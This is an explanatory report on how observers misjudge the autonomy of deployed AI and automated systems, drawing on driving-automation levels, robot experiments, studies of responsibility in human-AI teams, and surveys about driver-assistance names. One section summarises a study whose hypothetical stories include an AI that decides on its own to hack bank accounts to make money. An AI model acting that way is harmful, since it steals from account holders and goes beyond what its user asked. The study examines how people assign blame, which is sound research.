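# Why observers misjudge how autonomous a deployed AI system is

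## What autonomy means and what counts as misjudging it

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without people. Most AI systems in everyday use fall somewhere between full autonomy and complete dependence on people. Some cars steer themselves while a driver watches the road. Driverless taxis carry passengers across a city and sometimes send requests for advice to remote staff. AI agents, which are models with tools for actions such as running code or sending messages, may work for seconds or hours between human instructions. Journalists, regulators and the public have to judge from outside how much such systems do alone, and they often get it wrong. They may credit a system with independence it lacks, or take it for a tool under human control when nobody is really checking it.

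Autonomy is how much of a named task a system carries out, under stated conditions, without a person acting, deciding or checking. Judging it therefore requires specifying the system, the task, the conditions and the people involved. An airport shuttle train can run all day on its enclosed track without a driver, but the same control system would be useless on a city street. The answer also depends on the task, since the shuttle drives itself but airport staff decide when it runs. It depends on which people are considered, too, because a passenger in a driverless taxi may do nothing for a whole trip even though a remote worker advised the car along the way.

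*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), which reports experiments on how people assign causes to AI, treats autonomy as a matter of degree along several dimensions, including the setting in which the system works. The researcher Kaber, whose account appears in *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (2026), regards autonomy as more than a high degree of automation and considers the demands a system places on its environment, on the people who work with it and on the procedures of the task. By that standard, a machine that needs a fenced track and an attendant is not very autonomous, even if it runs smoothly.

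### Capability, permission and use

People commonly use the word "autonomy" for three different quantities. Capability is what a system could do alone if people allowed it to. Granted autonomy is what the people in charge permit it to do without asking. Exercised autonomy is what it actually does alone in use.

Capability, granted autonomy and exercised autonomy can differ, even in ordinary life. An email program may be able to write and send replies, but if its owner has set it to save drafts only, its capability exceeds its granted autonomy. A company may let an automatic phone menu handle every incoming call even though the menu sends half the callers to the wrong desk, in which case the granted autonomy exceeds the capability. *Litigating Partial Autonomy* (Robertson, 2024) describes a case from December 2022 in which exercised autonomy exceeded what was granted. German police tried for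 fifteen minutes to stop a Tesla that was holding about 110 kilometres per hour on the Autobahn while its driver lay back with eyes apparently closed. Tesla's driver assistance requires constant human supervision, but the car had none during that time.

Published definitions of autonomy for AI agents divide along the same lines, which explains some of the confusion between them. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), an agent's autonomy is the most complex class of tasks it can finish from end to end with acceptable reliability. That is capability. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, mean the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, which is close to granted autonomy. They argue that developers can choose this extent separately from the agent's skill. A very capable agent has low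 autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and an agent with no tool but a calculator has high autonomy if it runs unwatched in the background. (Their "user" may be another AI system, so an agent that answers only to a second program can count as closely supervised on their definition, though no person is watching.)

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic tried to measure exercised autonomy by timing how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked before it stopped. Anthropic called this an imperfect proxy, since a better model may finish the same job sooner and so appear less autonomous. It also concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than they exercised, a gap it named a "deployment overhang".

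Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, found no standard way of classifying or measuring how autonomous an agent is. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. A high score on such a benchmark shows what an agent could do, but not whether anyone allows it to.

### The SAE driving levels

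The best-known scheme for classifying machines by the human's role covers road vehicles. SAE International, an association of engineers, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and revised the wording in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026). At Level 0 a human does all the driving. At Level 1 the car gives sustained support with steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both at once, while the driver supervises continually. At Level 3 the car drives itself under defined conditions, but a human must take over after an alert or an evident malfunction. A Level 4 car also drives itself under defined conditions, but does not need a human to take over to reduce the risk. A Level 5 car is not limited to defined conditions and can drive wherever a person could.

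Levels 2 and 4 differ mostly in who watches the road. A Level 2 system steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to catch events that it cannot recognise or respond to. A Level 4 system also watches the road. If something fails, or if the car is about to leave the conditions it was designed for, the system brings it to a safe state, for example by pulling onto the shoulder and switching on the hazard lamps. The person inside is a passenger and may sleep. Waymo's driverless taxis are at Level 4 (Božović, 2026, *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*). Robertson reported in 2024 that Tesla classed both Autopilot and Full Self-Driving as Level 2. An onlooker sees the wheel turn by itself in both kinds of car and cannot tell whether the driver or the system is responsible for watching the road.

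A Level 4 vehicle can still receive human help. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the previous edition, lists a remote assistant among the people who may support one. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE updates its levels of driving automation* describes remote assistance as information or advice for a driverless vehicle that has met a situation it cannot handle alone. The vehicle still controls its own movements. In teleoperation, which SAE calls remote driving, a distant person steers, brakes or accelerates. The level also depends on what the distant person does. If a car relies even occasionally on someone to take over when the system fails, SAE places it at Level 3.

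People infer things from the SAE levels that the levels do not measure. A higher level does not mean greater skill. Airport shuttles on closed courses reached Level 4 decades ago, but a Level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather faces a much harder technical problem. A level also describes the feature in use, not the whole car, so one car may offer Level 2 assistance on the motorway and Level 4 parking. SAE also excludes the choice of destination and route from the driving task.

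The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the system to do, and nobody measures it. A Level 4 prototype remains at Level 4 even while a test driver supervises every metre, so a person is doing more than the level suggests. A driver who ignores the road in a Level 1 car is still the driver on paper, but is doing less than the level suggests. A correct level can therefore mislead anyone who reads it as a report of what people did on a given trip.

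### Four stages of a task

A single number also doesn't show which parts of a task involve people. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), written to help designers decide which functions of a system to automate and how far, separates four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each can be automated to a different degree, from not at all to completely.

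An airport baggage scanner shows how autonomy can vary by stage. The machine captures the image by itself. An officer studies the image and decides whether the bag needs a search. After the officer presses a button, the conveyor automatically moves the bag to a side lane. The system is autonomous at the first and fourth stages but depends on a person at the second and third. Calling it "semi-autonomous" would be fair, but a listener wouldn't learn from the label whether a person had looked at the bag.

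The same division makes the driving levels clearer. A Level 2 car automates action far more completely than perception and understanding, and the stage it handles best, steering, is the one everyone can observe. In a Level 4 taxi with remote assistance, people help with the analysis and decision stages. A remote worker may tell the car that a blocked lane will not clear, or approve a way around it. The car carries out every action, and outsiders cannot see that anyone helped.

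### Over-attribution and under-attribution

Over-attribution is judging a system to be more autonomous than it is, and under-attribution is judging it to be less so. Either error can be identified at a given stage by comparing the share of the work that people do or check with the share the observer thinks they do or check. An observer who underestimates that share over-attributes autonomy, and one who overestimates it under-attributes autonomy. The comparison is meaningful only if both shares refer to the same task, conditions and way of counting.

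How human involvement is counted matters a great deal. In a hypothetical example, a company's delivery robots make 1,000 trips of 30 minutes each. On 40 trips, the robot gets stuck and a staff member steers it remotely for 2 minutes. Staff also approve every route before the robot leaves.

| Question | Calculation | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| On what share of trips did staff steer? | 40 of 1,000 trips | 4% |
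| For what share of running time did staff steer? | 80 of 30,000 minutes | about 0.27% |
| What share of routes did staff approve? | 1,000 of 1,000 routes | 100% |

Each percentage is correct for what it measures. The company could advertise that its robots drive themselves 99.7% of the time, a critic could reply that humans approve every trip, and both statements would be true. The intervention rate, meaning how often people step in, could be given as one rescue per 25 trips or one per 12.5 hours of running. Under SAE's convention for road vehicles, route approval would not count as part of driving.

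A resident who passes one of these robots on the pavement might suppose that an employee is steering it by camera along a route the robot chose. The resident would under-attribute autonomy at the acting stage, where the robot works alone almost all the time, and over-attribute it at the deciding stage, where no robot leaves without approval. If asked for one overall verdict, the resident might say "partly autonomous", which would sound well informed despite both errors.

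Even the 100% figure can mislead. If staff approve each route in a second and have never turned one down, their oversight is nominal, meaning that the human check exists on paper but rarely changes what the system does. An observer who learns of the approvals and concludes that people choose the routes is then under-attributing autonomy, even though the approvals are real. To tell whether oversight is nominal, the observer also needs to know the share of routes that staff alter or refuse.

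### What would make the errors systematic

Misjudgement is systematic when someone who knows the kind of system and the observer's position can predict whether the observer will overestimate or underestimate the system's autonomy. If some people overestimated the robots' autonomy and others underestimated it, with no pattern, the errors would be noise. Systematic misjudgement does not require everyone to err in the same direction. Customers might reliably overestimate autonomy and regulators reliably underestimate it, and the average of their guesses could be close to the truth even though both groups were wrong.

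There are at least four candidate explanations for a predictable direction, and more than one may hold at once.

People may infer a system's independence from the behaviour they can see. If so, they should overestimate its autonomy when its helpers are out of sight and underestimate it when a person is conspicuously present, whatever that person is doing. *Toward RAPS* (Sousa Silva, Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives some early support for this from an experiment with 76 participants. Each participant played three rounds of a game with a distant robot that collected resources. In one round the robot asked which resource to collect next, in another it asked for a yes or no to its own choice, and in another it just announced its choice. Its abilities were the same in all three. Its average scores for perceived autonomy were 4.1, 4.4 and 4.9 respectively on a seven-point scale. The differences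 are modest and partly accurate, because a robot that asks does leave more of the decision to the human. But participants also rated the robot that asked as less *able* to establish a course of action, mistaking the way it communicated for a limit on its abilities.

People who know the facts may also have reasons to misrepresent them. Whether they overstate or understate a system's autonomy should depend on their interests, and may change with the audience. Robertson discusses "autonowashing", the practice of exaggerating a vehicle's autonomous abilities to attract customers, and also the opposite temptation to understate them. Some in the car industry use the label "Level 2+" for advanced systems that still rely on a supervising driver. Widen and Koopman, whom Robertson quotes, infer that the label lets companies promote a technology without the regulatory scrutiny that a higher level would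 bring, and continue to hold the driver responsible for crashes. That is an inference about motive, though the incentives they describe are real.

Observers may instead misjudge autonomy because everyday vocabulary offers little besides "autonomous" and "controlled". Speakers would then describe a mixed system with one word or the other, and listeners would overestimate or underestimate its autonomy accordingly. SAE's 2021 edition discouraged both terms. It warned that saying a driver "does not have control" may wrongly suggest the loss of all human authority, and it advised writers to describe what the driver or the system does. If vocabulary is the main cause, more precise descriptions should reduce the error even among people with no technical knowledge.

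Finally, beliefs may lag behind systems that change fast. Anthropic found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work by Claude Code (the top one in a thousand) nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anyone still relying on an impression from October would have under-attributed autonomy by January. People can also over-attribute autonomy when a company adds human checks to a system they remember as running alone. If lag is the cause, judgments should err towards how the system used to work, and the errors should fade once it stops changing.

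The evidence on all four is limited to errors that somebody exposed. A reporter who finds a room full of remote operators behind a supposedly independent machine has witnesses to support the story. A safeguard that nobody carries out leaves much less evidence, and may be discovered only after an accident or an audit. Counting famous cases could therefore make over-attribution look like the more common mistake even if it is not. Insiders don't always know how autonomous a system is, either. Anthropic cautions that an agent that appears to run alone in Anthropic's records may have human reviewers at a later stage in a customer's business, where Anthropic cannot see them.

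## Experiments on how people judge whether a machine acts alone

Laboratory experiments avoid part of this selection problem because the experimenter knows from the start how much the machine does by itself. The classic experiment behind this research, Heider and Simmel's *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), involved no machine. The two psychologists showed students a short film of simple moving geometric shapes. They asked a first group of 34 to write down what happened, as Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism* recounts. Only one student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. The rest wrote about living beings, mostly people, and described collisions as fights. *Perception in dynamic scenes* (2019), a later study of similar cartoons, calls this kind of interpretation almost inevitable.

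These students may all have understood that a person moved the shapes. They knew they were watching a film, and a person can say that a triangle "wants" to get out without believing that it moves itself. Many of the experiments below measure whether people describe a thing as if it had intentions, which isn't enough to show that they believe it acts without people.

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes three factors that affect when people see human qualities in things that aren't human, and *Anthropomorphism of Robots* (Crowell, 2019) explains them with examples. First, people know more about humans than about anything else, so they use that knowledge to reason about unfamiliar things, especially things that look or move like a person. Eyes or a voice can be enough to trigger this, according to Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*. Second, people want to understand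 and predict what is around them. In one experiment, people who watched a video of two dogs attributed more human qualities to the dog whose behaviour was harder to predict. Third, people who lack social connection are more likely to find it in objects.

If the theory is right, hidden human help may make a robot seem more like a being with its own mind, even though the robot is doing less of the work. A distant operator who speaks through the robot gives it a fluent voice, and one who improvises makes it harder to predict. Both should strengthen the impression of a mind. Epley and his co-authors did not set out to explain judgments of autonomy, so this is an inference from their theory and needs its own evidence.

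### Human-like behaviour and the iCub robot

Marchesi, De Tommaso and colleagues at the Italian Institute of Technology tested how a robot's behaviour changes the way people describe it. *Belief in sharing the same phenomenological experience* (2021) reports their three experiments with iCub, a humanoid robot about the size of a child. Live Science's *Human-like robot tricks people into thinking it has a mind* describes the procedure. Each participant sat in a room with iCub and watched three two-minute videos of animals. With some participants, the robot introduced itself, asked their names, kept eye contact and reacted to the videos with laughter or awe. It ignored the others and beeped like a parking sensor.

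Before and after the videos, participants took a test with 34 scenarios. Each scenario showed three pictures of iCub doing something, and participants chose between two descriptions of it. When iCub picked a tool from a table, for example, they could say that it had grasped the closest object or that it was fascinated by tool use. People who had met the sociable iCub became more likely to choose descriptions that gave it wishes and feelings, while those who had met the beeping one kept choosing the mechanical descriptions. *Task sharing with the humanoid robot iCub* (2022) found that sharing a task with the robot also made people more likely to explain its behaviour in terms of intentions.

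The robot followed its researchers' program whether it laughed or beeped, so a change in its independence did not cause the change in descriptions. This fits the idea that people infer a system's inner workings from the behaviour they observe. But the test had no question about whether anyone was operating iCub. A participant who suspected a hidden operator would have had good reason to choose "fascinated", because a human operator can be fascinated. A higher score could therefore come from someone who thought the robot was less autonomous.

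In Crowell's experiment, ninety-nine students watched a video, about three and a half minutes long, of a student chatting with a robot. Beforehand, half heard that the robot had artificial intelligence and acted by itself, and half heard that a person in another room controlled it. Crowell expected the supposedly independent robot to seem more human. Instead, participants attributed more human social qualities, such as being friendly or rude, to the robot they believed was under remote control. Crowell suspects that they were describing the person behind it.

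*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test, in which people rated autonomy itself. The 256 participants read about an imaginary office assistant called Corion. In one version, Corion had senses, moods and emotions, and had once felt intense pleasure at a cool breeze. In the other, it felt nothing. People who read the first version rated Corion's autonomy about 37 points higher on a 100-point scale. In a separate experiment, describing Corion as autonomous raised its perceived capacity to feel by about 30 points.

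Signs of feeling can therefore make people rate an AI as more autonomous, even when the feelings don't affect how much human help it gets. But the questions measured autonomy as how far people thought Corion could control itself or decide its own goals. Someone could rate Corion highly on both and still assume that staff checked its work every evening.

### Telling people who controls a robot

In *Questioning Wizard of Oz*, Nasir, Oppliger and colleagues (2022) asked people directly who controlled a robot, in a setting where the researchers knew the answer. In the Wizard of Oz method, which is common in robotics research, a person secretly operates a robot that participants may take to be independent. The concern is that participants would behave differently if they knew. To test this, the team had a robot tell participants in advance that a person was operating it.

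Twenty-nine students and staff of a Swiss technical university each played three rounds of the board game Connect 4 against a computer, with a small humanoid robot as their teammate. The robot suggested moves and chatted afterwards. A human operator always controlled it from a booth behind the participant's chair, listening over an audio link. Just before the game, the robot told 11 participants that a human was controlling it, told nine that it was fully autonomous, and told the other nine nothing about how it was controlled.

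At the end of the roughly half-hour session, participants rated the robot from 1 (entirely controlled by humans) to 5 (entirely autonomous). Nasir and colleagues counted 1 or 2 as "controlled", 4 or 5 as "autonomous", and 3 as "unsure".

| What the robot said | Participants | Judged it autonomous | Judged it controlled | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human controls it (true) | 11 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
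| It is fully autonomous (false) | 9 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Nothing | 9 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 29 | 12 | 9 | 8 |

Only three of the 11 people who heard the truth gave it as their answer. Three others judged the robot autonomous even though it had told them it was not. The lie was no more convincing, since as many people rejected it as accepted it. Nasir and colleagues suggest that participants may have kept their existing ideas about robots, or may have believed the announcement at first and changed their minds during the game.

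The sample is too small to establish how much hearing the truth helped. Among people who heard it, 27% judged the robot autonomous, compared with 56% of those who heard nothing. The announcement may have had a large effect, but the difference could also be due to chance. If the announcement had no effect, a gap at least this big would still appear in about 36% of experiments of this size (by Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for small tables). The 27% figure is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 61%. The table therefore shows that disclosure failed with some people, but not that it fails in general.

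The middle of the scale is also ambiguous. A Connect 4 program worked out the moves, and the operator passed its advice on through the robot. In terms of the four stages described earlier, software analysed the game, a person decided what the robot would say and do, and the robot carried it out. A participant who answered 3 might have been unsure, or might have meant "partly", which would have been a good answer. Some of those who called the robot autonomous may have been thinking about its skill at the game, and their judgment of that was not far off.

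The announcement did affect participants' behavior. After the game, the robot asked them to prove that they were human, and those who had been told it was autonomous put more effort into their replies than those who had been told about the operator. Willingness to follow the robot's advice also differed between some groups in the second and third rounds, but only with marginal statistical significance. Ratings of the robot's likeability, intelligence and trustworthiness did not differ reliably. Participants seem to have heard the announcement and acted on it to some extent, without adopting it as their final view of the robot.

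Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues, in *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust* (2025), made the human operator much harder to ignore. They invited 33 people to a house at the University of Hertfordshire to look after an absent friend's cat with help from Pepper, a humanoid robot. An operator controlled Pepper throughout, but they told 16 participants that it was autonomous. They told the other 17 that a person was controlling it, showed them the control room, and had the operator come in before each task to adjust the robot and declare it ready.

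The two groups differed little. Thirteen of the 16 people in the "autonomous" group showed the robot an identity document when it asked, as did 12 of the 17 in the "controlled" group. Seven people in the first group and eight in the second danced with it. Fallahi and colleagues also measured four kinds of trust, and only sincerity differed, with the supposedly autonomous robot rated 6.36 against 5.16. With four independent ratings, chance alone would produce at least one such difference about 19% of the time. The groups also happened to differ in conscientiousness, a personality trait connected with following rules.

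Fallahi and his co-authors report no check on what participants believed about the robot at the end. The Connect 4 experiment makes that omission important. If many of the 17 decided that Pepper was running by itself, or many of the 16 guessed that somebody was steering it, the two groups had much the same beliefs. Their experiment shows that *telling* people about an operator had little effect on trust in a short visit, but it leaves open whether *believing* in one has an effect.

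Such statements do sometimes influence people. For *Differences in Interaction Patterns and Perception for Teleoperated and Autonomous Humanoid Robots*, Bennett, Williams and colleagues also recruited 33 people and used a robot that a human always operated. Participants arranged some objects on a small model of a room and then instructed the robot to copy the arrangement at full size. Those who believed a person was operating the robot used an average of 205 words, compared with 73 among those who believed it was autonomous. Word counts varied hugely in the first group, so a few very talkative people may account for much of its average. Still, participants apparently spoke differently when they thought a person was listening, even though the robot's replies came from the same short list.

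### Measuring perceived autonomy

One problem with these experiments is that a single question has to cover several aspects of autonomy. Sousa Silva and colleagues designed their Robot Autonomy Perception Scale to divide these among 15 statements, which participants rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average rating is the robot's perceived autonomy. Five groups of three statements cover the robot's ability to sense, to plan, to act, to pursue goals, and to do all this without outside control. One statement is that the robot can operate without the direct intervention of humans, and another is that it can sense its surroundings.

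When the robot in the resource-collecting game described earlier asked needless questions, people rated it lower on planning, acting and freedom from control, but not on sensing or pursuing goals. Separate ratings show which part of the robot's work people misjudged, which a single overall rating would not.

The average is harder to use because only the statements about control directly address whether the robot depends on people. A remotely operated robot with good cameras and nimble arms could deserve high marks for sensing and acting, and so get a fairly high average even if a person made all its decisions. The scale mixes what this report calls capability with exercised autonomy, so the control score is the first one to check for over-attribution. The scale is also at an early stage of validation. The 15 answers are highly consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum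 of 1, was 0.93), but this does not show that people distinguish five components.

### Responsibility in teams of people and AI

In most experiments relevant to under-attribution, participants judge who is responsible when something goes wrong. The reasoning is that people hold an agent responsible for what it chose freely, so participants who put more of the responsibility on a human working with an AI may think the AI was only carrying out orders.

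Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked 1,801 people in four studies to divide responsibility for a mistake at a bank between two team members, on a scale of 100. The team processes loan applications, and an internal investigation finds that it has, for example, discriminated against applicants or lent people more than they could repay. One team member is always human, and the other is an AI system in half the stories and a human colleague in the rest. The human team member was the participant in some versions and somebody else in others.

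| Study | Who the human was | Human's share with an AI partner | Human's share with a human partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | The participant | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7 |
| 2 (602 people), serious harm | Another employee | 64.6 or 65.6 | 51.4 | 13 or 14 |
| 2, minor harm | Another employee | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11 |
| 3 (296 people) | The participant | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10 |
| 4 (601 people) | Another employee | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9 |
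| 4 | The participant | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10 |

The human's share of responsibility was higher with an AI partner than with a human one every time, by 7 to 14 points. (The paper gives two different averages for serious harm in the second study. The lower one agrees better with its combined effect of 12.15 points.) Participants gave the human more responsibility even when they were judging themselves and could have blamed the machine. The samples are far larger than in the robot experiments. In the first study, though, participants with an AI partner still took slightly less than half of the responsibility and left the rest with the AI.

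In the second study, Nyilasy and colleagues also asked which team member had more autonomy. When the partner was an AI, participants placed the human at about 70 on a scale where 50 would mean equality. When both were human, the figure was about 53. A mediation analysis estimated that 5.33 points of the 12.15-point effect on responsibility, a little under half, were explained by these autonomy ratings. The fourth study tested another explanation, that people see less of a mind in an AI. Participants did, but this did not predict how they divided the responsibility.

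This is the best evidence so far that low perceived autonomy goes together with human blame, but it does not show which causes which. Participants assigned responsibility first and rated autonomy second, on similar sliders, so those who had just put most of the responsibility on the human might have rated the human as more autonomous to be consistent. A stronger experiment would change how autonomous the AI seemed and test whether responsibility followed. The team did not preregister its hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data, although it made the data public afterwards. A statistical fluke seems unlikely because all four studies found the same result, but the mediation result is less certain because the team tested it in only one of them.

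The stories also left out what each team member had done. Participants knew that the team had made an error, but not whether the AI had proposed the bad loans or whether the human had read the files. They had to guess how such teams work, and many seem to have assumed that the human has the final say. That is true in some banks, but in others the human's approval is a formality.

### A tool that people still hold responsible

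Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, found a case in which responsibility did not match perceived independence. In their stories, a person does all the driving while an AI assistant only gives warnings, either by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The assistant was either on or off, and the drive ended in either a crash or a narrow escape. Each of 746 people read one version and rated the responsibility of the driver and of the assistant on a scale from −100 to 100.

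When the car crashed, participants rated the assistant 47 points more responsible and the driver 28 points less responsible if the assistant was on than if it was off. Yet they consistently called the assistant a tool, whether it was on or off and whether or not the car crashed. In a second study, 194 people read the crash story with the mention of AI removed, and switching the device on made no reliable difference to how responsible they judged anyone to be.

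The effect of the outcome is even stronger evidence that these responsibility ratings don't measure perceived autonomy. With the assistant switched on, its average responsibility rating was 86 points higher when the driver avoided the crash than when the car crashed, a difference of almost half the length of the scale. But the assistant was equally autonomous in both stories, where it gave a warning and left the driving to a human. People's view of it as a tool was also the same.

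The results of Longin and colleagues and the bank studies are compatible, even though the driver lost responsibility to the AI and the bank employee gained it, because the studies used different comparisons. Longin and colleagues compared a driver with a working assistant to a driver whose assistant was off, so the AI added another possible bearer of responsibility. The bank studies compared an employee with an AI partner to one with a human partner, so the AI replaced a person. Someone can think that an AI deserves some responsibility and that a human colleague would deserve more.

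### Judging what caused the harm

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, by María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado, removes the ambiguity of the bank stories by specifying who decided what. In each story, somebody steals money by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated how much the human and the AI each caused the loss on separate scales from 0 to 100, so both could receive high ratings.

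| What happens in the story | Human's rating as a cause | AI's rating as a cause |
|---|---|---|
| A human orders an AI to make money by hacking | 82 | 62 |
| A human asks an AI to make money, and the AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 |
| An AI chooses both the goal and the method | 48 | 78 |
| An AI orders a human to make money by hacking | about 84 | 56 |
| An AI asks a human to make money, and the human chooses hacking | about 92 | about 26 |

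The first two rows fit the idea that responsibility follows autonomy. Once the AI chose the method, people saw it, rather than the human, as the main cause. The bank studies are then easy to reconcile with these experiments, because people hold the AI responsible when they are told that it decided and lean towards the human when they aren't told who did.

The AI in the third row is much more independent because it forms the plan to get money without any request, but its rating as a cause stayed about the same. Ratings of this kind may reflect whether an AI made the crucial choice but not further differences in how much it did alone.

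The last two rows reverse the roles. A human scored 82 for giving the order to hack and about 84 for following it, while an AI scored 56 and 62 for the same acts. People judged humans to be stronger causes than AIs that did the same thing. Carro and Lagnado think perceived autonomy may again be the reason, since a human can refuse an order and an AI may seem bound to obey. That is plausible, but people may also expect more of humans, whatever they think about the AI's freedom to act.

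Two further experiments changed which parties appeared in the story. When the story included the company that developed the AI, participants treated the company as a major cause and rated the user lower, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. The last experiment divided the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a software tool that carried it out. The user still asked for money without mentioning hacking, and supervised the AI no more or less closely than before. Even so, the user's rating as a cause dropped from 51 to 25, apparently because participants had more candidates to consider.

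### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a related pattern outside the laboratory the "moral crumple zone". When a largely automated system fails, people blame the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over what it did. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

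One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious mistakes, and much of the public discussion afterwards concentrated on those. Elish argues that the design of the automation, and the way it had shaped the pilots' experience and training, helped make such mistakes likely.

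The bank studies do not test the crumple zone, although participants did give the human more responsibility merely for having an AI partner. The concept requires that the human had little control, and participants were not told how much control the bank employee had. An experiment on the crumple zone would have to tell them, for instance, that the employee had four seconds per application and could not see the AI's reasons. If participants blamed that employee as much as one who had an hour and a full file, they would be ignoring a fact that ought to matter.

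A moral crumple zone can form even when the people who misplace the blame fully understand how autonomous the system is. A company that knows exactly how little its operator could do may still blame the operator because it is convenient. A court may hold the human responsible because the law gives it no way to punish a program.

### Whether blame shows what people believe about autonomy

Suppose an AI approves 1,000 loans and a clerk confirms each one after a brief glance. One observer thinks the clerk studied every application and made the decisions. Another knows the clerk decided almost nothing, and is angry about that because checking was the clerk's job. Both might give the clerk 80 points of responsibility out of 100, even though the first has badly underestimated the AI's autonomy and the second has judged it correctly.

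A responsibility score cannot distinguish these observers, because it reflects beliefs about who did the work as well as views about duty, whether a machine can be responsible for anything, and, as the driving study found, how things turned out. The second bank study suggests that beliefs about autonomy contribute to the score, but by its estimate more than half of the effect came from other factors.

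Even with a perfect measure of perceived autonomy, most of these stories could not show whether participants were wrong. An imaginary bank team, for example, has no actual division of labour to compare with their answers. Nyilasy and colleagues argue that participants should have split the responsibility evenly, since nothing in the story pointed to either team member. But people may reasonably draw on what they know about workplaces, where an employee usually has authority over the software, so their answers may have been right for a typical bank even if they would be wrong for a particular one.

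The evidence on the two errors is uneven. The Connect 4 experiment had a correct answer and found that people over-attributed autonomy, but it involved only 29 people. The responsibility experiments involved thousands and show a tendency to hold the human responsible, but they don't establish that anybody under-attributed autonomy. Researchers could get better evidence by showing people a recording of a real system at work, asking what share of its decisions a person had made or checked, and comparing the answers with the system's logs. A separate question about blame would show how closely judgments of blame and autonomy are related. Experiments on the product names of driver-assistance systems come nearer to this design, because there is a correct answer to whether the driver has to watch the road.

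## What driver-assistance names lead people to believe

In 2018 no driver-assistance system on the US market went beyond Level 2, so drivers had to watch the road whatever the system was called. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) tested what the names suggest by themselves. Interviewers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, telephoned a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers. Each driver heard two names, picked at random from five: Autopilot, Super Cruise, ProPilot Assist, Driving Assistant Plus and Traffic Jam Assist. For each name, the interviewers asked whether particular activities would be safe while the system was running. They did not mention the car brands or describe the systems.

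People gave the most permissive answers for every activity when asked about "Autopilot", Tesla's name. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of people who heard that name thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Six percent thought a nap would be acceptable, compared with 3% for the other names. About 800 people judged each name, so the 15-point gap on hands-off driving is very unlikely to be due to chance.

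By 2018 Autopilot had been in the news for years, partly because of a fatal crash in Florida in 2016. Respondents who recognised the name may have answered from what they knew about Teslas, so the survey can't show how much the word itself influenced them. But ordinary terms also create expectations. In *Drivers’ Perceptions of Functionality Implied by Terms Used to Describe Automation*, drivers rated 13 terms on a scale from 1 (the human is entirely responsible) to 7 (the vehicle is entirely responsible). Several terms implied a division of work that did not match their technical definitions.

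### The mistake about Super Cruise

Four of the five systems required hands on the wheel. The exception was Cadillac's Super Cruise, which let drivers take their hands off on certain motorways and used a camera to check that they were looking ahead. InsideEVs' *IIHS* reports that only 27% of the people who heard that name thought hands-off driving would be safe.

Judged by the manufacturers' own rules, Super Cruise, not Autopilot, was the name with the most wrong answers. Up to 73% of respondents thought hands-off driving was unsafe with Super Cruise, although Cadillac allows it, while 48% thought it was safe with Autopilot, although Tesla doesn't allow it. Only 21% thought it was safe with Traffic Jam Assist, according to Car Throttle's *Using Names Like 'Autopilot' For Assistance Systems Is Misleading, Survey Suggests*. That low figure may not reflect good judgment, because people who knew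 nothing about any of the five systems and said no every time out of caution would have been right about four of them.

Because the question was about safety, some of the 73% may have known that Cadillac allows hands-off driving and still thought it unsafe, which would not be under-attributing autonomy. The questions about naps and films avoid this problem because no Level 2 system allows either. For the same reason, they can only reveal over-attribution, so a survey made up of such questions would find errors only in that direction, whatever respondents believed.

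### Tesla's reply and the answers of owners

Tesla replied that the survey was "not representative of the perceptions of Tesla owners" or of people with experience of Autopilot. In its statement, printed in Digital Trends' *Study finds motorists overestimate Autopilot’s capabilities; Tesla disagrees*, the company pointed to its instructions to owners and its in-car warnings. It suggested that anyone who objected to the name "Autopilot" should also object to "automobile".

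The point about owners was fair, because few of Teoh's respondents had driven a car with a Level 2 system. In a 2021 survey, also for IIHS, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli asked similar questions of 604 regular users of Autopilot, Super Cruise or ProPILOT Assist. They published the results in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (2024). The Autopilot users' answers can be compared with those of the general public.

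| Activity judged safe with Autopilot on | Drivers who heard only the name, 2018 | Regular Autopilot users, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Taking both hands off the wheel | 48% | 47% (a few seconds), 29% (longer) |
| Talking on a mobile phone | 34% | 38% |
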